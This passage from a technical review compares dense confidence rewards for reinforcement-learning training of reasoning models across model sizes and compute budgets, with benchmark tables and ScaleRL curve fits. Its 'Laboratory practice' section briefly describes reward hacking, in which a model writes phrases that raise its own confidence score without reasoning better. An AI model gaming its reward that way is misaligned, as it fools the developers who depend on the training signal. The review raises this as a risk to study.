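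The reward applies only when every trace in the group has failed, so some of the gain could come from having any signal at all in those groups. But the quality of the signal also matters, because a poorly designed process reward can be worse than none. When Zhong and colleagues picked the reference chain at random, accuracy on DROP fell to 66.2%, 2.2 points below training without the step scores. Giving all steps equal weight also left accuracy slightly below that baseline, at 68.0%.

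### Questions about images

The broadest comparison outside text comes from Yoon and colleagues, whose method PDCR adapts PACR to questions about images. They found that PACR beat GRPO with DAPO's sampling rule by only 0.1 to 0.3 points on such questions. They attribute the small gain to PACR's min-max scaling, which puts every step on one scale. About 31% of the steps in their sample describe the image and the rest reason about it, so the reasoning steps mostly determine the scale.

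Suppose the returns of all steps range from −1 to 3, but those of the image-reading steps range only from 0.2 to 0.6. If all steps are scaled together from 0 to 1, the best and worst image-reading steps get 0.40 and 0.30, so the reward hardly distinguishes them. PDCR scales the image-reading steps separately from the others, so the best gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

To separate the two kinds, PDCR measures how much each step depends on the image:

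V = ln p(step | image, question, earlier steps) − ln p(step | white image, question, earlier steps).

A clustering rule then chooses the threshold on V that best divides the steps into two groups. The resulting labels matched GPT-5's for 76.2% of steps. Labeling every step "reasoning" would match for about 69%, so the classification is only modestly better than that.

Yoon and colleagues trained three models on the same questions and tested them on seven benchmarks of general image understanding, visual mathematics and resistance to visual illusions. The table shows average accuracy.

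| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.3 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| GRPO | 43.6 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| GRPO with DAPO's sampling rule | 44.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| PACR | 44.4 | 52.2 | 58.5 |
| PDCR with a random split | 44.1 | 52.3 | not reported |
| PDCR | 45.2 | 52.9 | 59.1 |

PDCR beat the sampling rule by 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7 points, so its gains don't come only from avoiding groups without a training signal. It also beat plain GRPO in 18 of the 21 model-benchmark combinations. These are the only published results that compare a dense confidence reward with the sampling rule alone, and they show a much clearer advantage for PDCR than for PACR.

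The random-split control shows that dividing the steps into two groups is not enough. However, two random groups have nearly the same range of returns as all the steps together, so scaling them separately changes little. The control therefore doesn't show whether PDCR benefits from recognizing image-reading steps or just from strengthening the signal on a minority of steps. Each step also keeps its own confidence gain, so the control doesn't test whether measuring confidence was necessary.

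Random variation between training runs could still explain the gains. If paired runs vary as much here as they did for Singh and colleagues, an average over three models has a margin of error of about 2.0 points, which is larger than PDCR's average lead of 1.3 points over GRPO. The margin could be smaller here because these benchmarks are larger, but Yoon and colleagues mention no repeated runs.

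A PACR training step took about 1.5 times as much computation as a GRPO step, and a PDCR step took slightly more, even though neither method generates extra text. PDCR learned faster than GRPO per step, but GRPO could have trained for about 50% more steps with the same computation, so the comparison doesn't show which method would be more accurate after equal training computation. PDCR's traces were shorter than GRPO's, which saves computation each time someone uses the model.

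## Results with larger models and longer training

Developers have tested dense confidence rewards on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, often on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Commercial laboratories train much larger models for much longer. Scale can refer to model size, the amount of training computation, or the difficulty and length of the problems. A gain can grow with one of these and shrink with another since, for instance, the same problems are easier for a larger model.

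### Gains by model size

The table shows gains in average accuracy over outcome-only training, in percentage points. Columns give the number of parameters.

| Method and baseline | 1.5 to 2 billion | 3 to 4 billion | 7 to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACR, Dr. GRPO | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| GRPO-VPS, GRPO | 2.6 (Qwen), 0.6 (Gemma) | | 1.1 |
| SHAPE, GRPO | 2.6 and 3.8 | 3.1 | |
| SPAE, DAPO | | 0.8 | 1.1 (Qwen), 0.1 (Llama) |
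| Progressive shaping, GRPO, science questions | 4.1 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| PDCR, GRPO with DAPO's sampling rule, image questions | | 1.1 | 0.9 and 0.7 |

The methods' gains show no common trend with model size. Between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, PACR's gain rises slightly and that of GRPO-VPS falls by more than half. Progressive shaping gains least at the middle size. Larger models make fewer errors, which leaves less room for improvement, but the trends still differ when gains are measured as a share of baseline errors. PACR removes 4.3% of its baseline's errors at the smaller size and 6.0% at the larger, while GRPO-VPS removes 4.4% and 2.3%.

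Differences between rows are weak evidence of the effect of model size. At 8 billion parameters, progressive shaping gained 5.8 points and SPAE gained 0.1. The progressive shaping result comes from multiple-choice science questions and a Qwen model, compared with a plain GRPO baseline that scored below a smaller model. The SPAE result comes mostly from mathematics and uses a Llama model that already wrote long reasoning, compared with a stronger baseline.

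Even within a study, something else usually changes along with model size. Yoon and colleagues trained the smallest PACR model on all of MATH and the others only on its harder levels. SPAE's two largest models come from different families, and the largest PDCR model belongs to a newer generation than the other two. The two Qwen models that Wang and colleagues trained with GRPO-VPS allow the best-controlled comparison, because they share a family, a training set and the main settings. The gain was 1.5 points smaller for the larger of these two models.

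That fall could still be due to chance. The paired runs of Singh and colleagues suggest that a gain measured with one pair of training runs has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The margin for the difference between two such gains is about 1.4 times as large, or 5 points. Detecting a fall of 1.5 points would take about twelve pairs of runs at each model size.

### The confidence signal in larger models

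Researchers have measured confidence in larger models than those they have trained with confidence rewards. Yoon and colleagues compared correct and wrong traces on models including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Wang and colleagues compared confidence with human step labels on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

| Model | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.738 |
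| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.757 | 0.774 | 0.741 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.787 | 0.848 | 0.735 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.756 | 0.771 | 0.741 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.803 | 0.844 | 0.765 |

Using a model 64 times as large raises F1 by only 0.051, mostly through better recall. The type of training seems to matter at least as much as size, since the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model beats the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Its higher score may partly come from flagging more steps, since it flagged 15% more than there were good ones, compared with 4% more for each of the two mathematics models. The labelled solutions came from an existing dataset, so the test doesn't show how well each model scores its own reasoning, which it would have to do in training.

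Larger models tend to commit to an answer earlier. Gai and colleagues measured this on chemistry questions with untrained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. At every threshold they tried, the share of traces with early certainty grew with model size, even among correct answers.

The pattern persisted after outcome-only training, but the differences were small. The score that progressive shaping penalizes is zero when confidence does not change and −0.70 when it rises steadily from 0 to 1. On this score, the three models averaged −0.033, −0.012 and +0.031 on science questions. On hard mathematics problems, models with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters averaged −0.52, −0.49 and −0.46. Scores differed by about 0.5 between subjects but by less than 0.07 between model sizes. The 4-billion-parameter mathematics model also belongs to a different family from the other two.

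A larger model may be certain early simply because it knows more answers without working them out. In that case, its confidence has less room to rise, so there is less for a dense reward to measure. The differences in confidence that GRPO-VPS uses as rewards add up to 0.95 if confidence rises from 0.05 to 1.00, but only 0.40 if it starts at 0.60. PACR's log gains shrink even more, from 3.00 to 0.51. Harder problems would leave more room for confidence to rise, so researchers testing model size should report whether the problems also became harder.

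A more accurate signal need not produce a larger training gain, because outcome-only training can also improve with model size. If the success rate on a question rises from 5% to 40%, the share of all-wrong groups of eight falls from 66% to 2%, so a larger model gets a usable outcome reward far more often. Tan, Geng and colleagues, in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones made better use of both data and computation. A method that mainly speeds up learning could therefore lose some of its advantage on larger models. The GRPO-VPS results fit this account but include too few runs to confirm it: the signal was equally accurate on the two mathematics models, while the accuracy gain was smaller on the larger one.

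### Speed and ceiling

The most useful tool for judging longer training comes from outcome-only experiments. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.) They fitted this curve to accuracy on held-out training problems:

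accuracy after compute C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply accuracy rises around that point. The model learns faster with a smaller C_mid or, past the midpoint, a larger B, but neither parameter affects the ceiling.

The fits predicted later results well for stable recipes. In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and results over the next 50,000 followed it closely. They called their final recipe ScaleRL.

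One of their comparisons shows that a method can learn faster but end at a lower accuracy. With a limit of about 14,000 tokens per answer, ScaleRL had C_mid = 2,542, B = 1.92 and A = 0.610. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the values were 11,272, 1.89 and 0.645. The table applies the formula to both, assuming a starting accuracy of 30%. It also includes a hypothetical method with the same ceiling as the short-limit run but half its C_mid, so it learns exactly twice as fast as that run.

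| GPU-hours | Short limit | Short limit, twice as fast | Long limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 51.8 | 57.9 | 34.3 |
| 8,000 | 57.9 | 60.1 | 41.8 |
| 16,000 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 52.8 |
| 32,000 | 60.8 | 60.9 | 60.3 |
| 64,000 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| Ceiling | 61.0 | 61.0 | 64.5 |

After 4,000 GPU-hours, the short limit leads by more than 17 points, but the long limit overtakes it at around 35,000. The crossing would come at about 40,000 if accuracy started at 20%, and at about 28,000 if it started at 40%. Similarly, increasing the batch size from 512 to 2,048 raised the ceiling from 0.605 to 0.645 but almost quadrupled C_mid.

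The hypothetical method never falls behind the ordinary short-limit run, but its lead shrinks from 6.1 points at 4,000 hours to 2.2 at 8,000 and less than one at 16,000. A study that stopped at 8,000 hours would report a gain about as large as those of PACR and SHAPE, even though the hypothetical method and the ordinary run have the same ceiling.

Measuring confidence takes extra compute, which raises C_mid. If a dense method needs 20% fewer steps but each step takes 20% longer, its C_mid in GPU-hours falls by only 4%. The ceiling stays the same unless the reward also changes what the model eventually learns.

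### What the short runs measured

Short runs mostly measure how fast accuracy improves. Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their curve fits, because accuracy rises almost in a straight line during that period and early instabilities can distort the curve. With their usual batch of 768 answers, that period covers about 1,000 training steps and 768,000 answers. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Gai and colleagues evaluated had generated about 512,000 answers, if their batch size counts questions, and SHAPE's runs generated about 369,000. Both also used shorter answer limits than Khatri and colleagues did. Both experiments were therefore smaller than the early period that Khatri and colleagues excluded.

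The comparison is rough, because small models trained on a few thousand problems may level off sooner. Yoon and colleagues describe PACR as converging to a higher accuracy than Dr. GRPO, and their learning curves do flatten, though a curve that looks flat can still be rising slowly. In the table above, the short limit gains only 2.2 points between 8,000 and 16,000 hours, which would be hard to see on a plot of the whole run. PACR's average lead was 2.5 to 3.0 points, so a similar rise in the baseline would remove most of that lead.

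Larger models have the same problem. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used outcome-only GRPO to train one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code, sampling 8,192 answers per step. After 200 steps, they fitted both the curve above, which has a ceiling, and a simpler law in which accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they continued training to step 350, the mathematics run stayed closer to the simpler law, while the mixed run began to level off.

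Under the simpler law, if accuracy rises by 2 points with every doubling of compute, a method that learns 1.5 times as fast stays 2 × log₂(1.5) ≈ 1.2 points ahead until the methods approach their ceilings. A lead that persists for hundreds of steps is therefore not evidence of a higher ceiling.

Most of the changes that Khatri and colleagues tested on ScaleRL affected speed. They removed one component at a time, including ScaleRL's method of normalizing advantages, and retrained for 16,000 GPU-hours. Every version reached the same ceiling to within their error margin of 2 points. A dense confidence reward also works by adjusting advantages, so a natural first guess is that it would affect speed too, although none of these experiments tested a reward for intermediate steps.

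Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling of their earlier, weaker recipe from 0.52 to 0.61 by calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. The same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of ScaleRL was in place. A dense reward could likewise produce a large gain over plain GRPO and almost none over a strong recipe. The upper clipping limit also changed the ceiling under DAPO's loss, so it is more important to know whether the GRPO baseline for GRPO-VPS used the same raised limit as the dense method.

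Some dense rewards that help early in training could also hold the model back later. As a model improves, more groups contain only right answers. If it solves a question 95% of the time, about two out of three groups of eight answers will be entirely right. Khatri and colleagues found that leaving groups with identical rewards out of the batch raised their baseline's ceiling. PACR and GRPO-VPS instead keep updating on these groups, with confidence as the only signal, and confidence alone did much worse than outcomes alone in the GRPO-VPS ablation. SPAE avoids this problem by using DAPO's sampling rule.

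Fitting curves to both methods would distinguish faster learning from a higher performance ceiling, provided that the hours counted include the time spent measuring confidence. The comparison would still need several runs, because papers on most dense methods claim gains of only one to three points. The ceilings of three identical ScaleRL runs varied by up to 1.5 points in either direction, even with 1,000 held-out problems and 16 answers to each. AIME would be a poor basis for such curves, because Cheng and colleagues found results on individual benchmarks less stable than the average across benchmarks.

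### Harder problems and longer reasoning

In Gai and colleagues' Countdown experiments, the benefit of gradual reasoning first grew with difficulty, then shrank on the hardest puzzles, where the model failed with or without it. Gains may therefore peak at intermediate difficulty, although Gai and colleagues expect progressive shaping to help more as problems get harder.

Outcome-only training can also help on tasks where success is rare. Cheng and colleagues tested their 14-billion-parameter mathematics model on BoxNet, a task outside its training data. Training raised the model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. A dense method would have to improve on these results, not just on those of the untrained model.

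Longer reasoning reduces the relative overhead of some dense rewards but makes them less precise. With eight segments, SHAPE's forced answers lengthen a 4,000-token trace by up to 26%, but a 32,000-token trace by only 3%. Each segment of the longer trace averages 4,000 tokens, so a page of good work and a later mistake can receive the same confidence reward. Using more segments would make the rewards more precise but increase the overhead.

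Methods that shorten reasoning may not sacrifice later accuracy, even though the ceiling was higher with a 32,000-token limit. ScaleRL usually controls length by interrupting long traces and making the model answer. When Khatri and colleagues used a length penalty instead, the ceiling stayed within the error margin. A higher token limit also lets a model write more when a problem requires it without rewarding length, and a dense reward might remove only wasted text.

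SHAPE's advantage in preventing runaway answers may shrink at larger scale, because larger models trained with a good outcome-only recipe may produce few of them. Khatri and colleagues found that training often became unstable when 10 to 15% of answers hit the length limit. With ScaleRL, the rate stayed below 5% for most of training on the 8-billion-parameter model and below 2% on Llama-4 Scout, a much larger model that uses only part of its network for each token.

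### Laboratory practice

DeepSeek trained R1 mainly with outcome rewards and without a process reward model. Yoon and colleagues cite DeepSeek's 2025 paper for the point that training without a separate reward model lowers the risk of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. Dense confidence rewards don't need a separate model either, but some of this risk remains because the model in training produces both the reasoning and the confidence score. It could learn to write phrases that make the known answer more likely without reasoning any better, and a longer run gives it more time to find them. The outcome reward limits the damage, because a wrong final answer still lowers the score.

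Khatri and colleagues compared ScaleRL with public recipes, including versions of those used to train DeepSeek's R1, Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax-M1. The public recipes differ in loss function, numerical precision and how they schedule generation and updates. In these experiments, every recipe used a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no reward for intermediate progress. Khatri and colleagues list dense rewards as a subject for future work.

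According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported in its April 2026 announcement of Muse Spark that training scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of reinforcement-learning steps. This trend could occur with or without a reward for intermediate steps, so it gives little information about rewards.

Published recipes may also lag behind what laboratories use. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* compares reinforcement learning to mixture-of-experts models such as Scout. It describes open implementations of these models as far behind the laboratories' own code, because experiments are expensive and the engineering is difficult, and reinforcement learning as somewhat more approachable. The absence of confidence rewards from public recipes is therefore weak evidence that laboratories have tried them and found no benefit.
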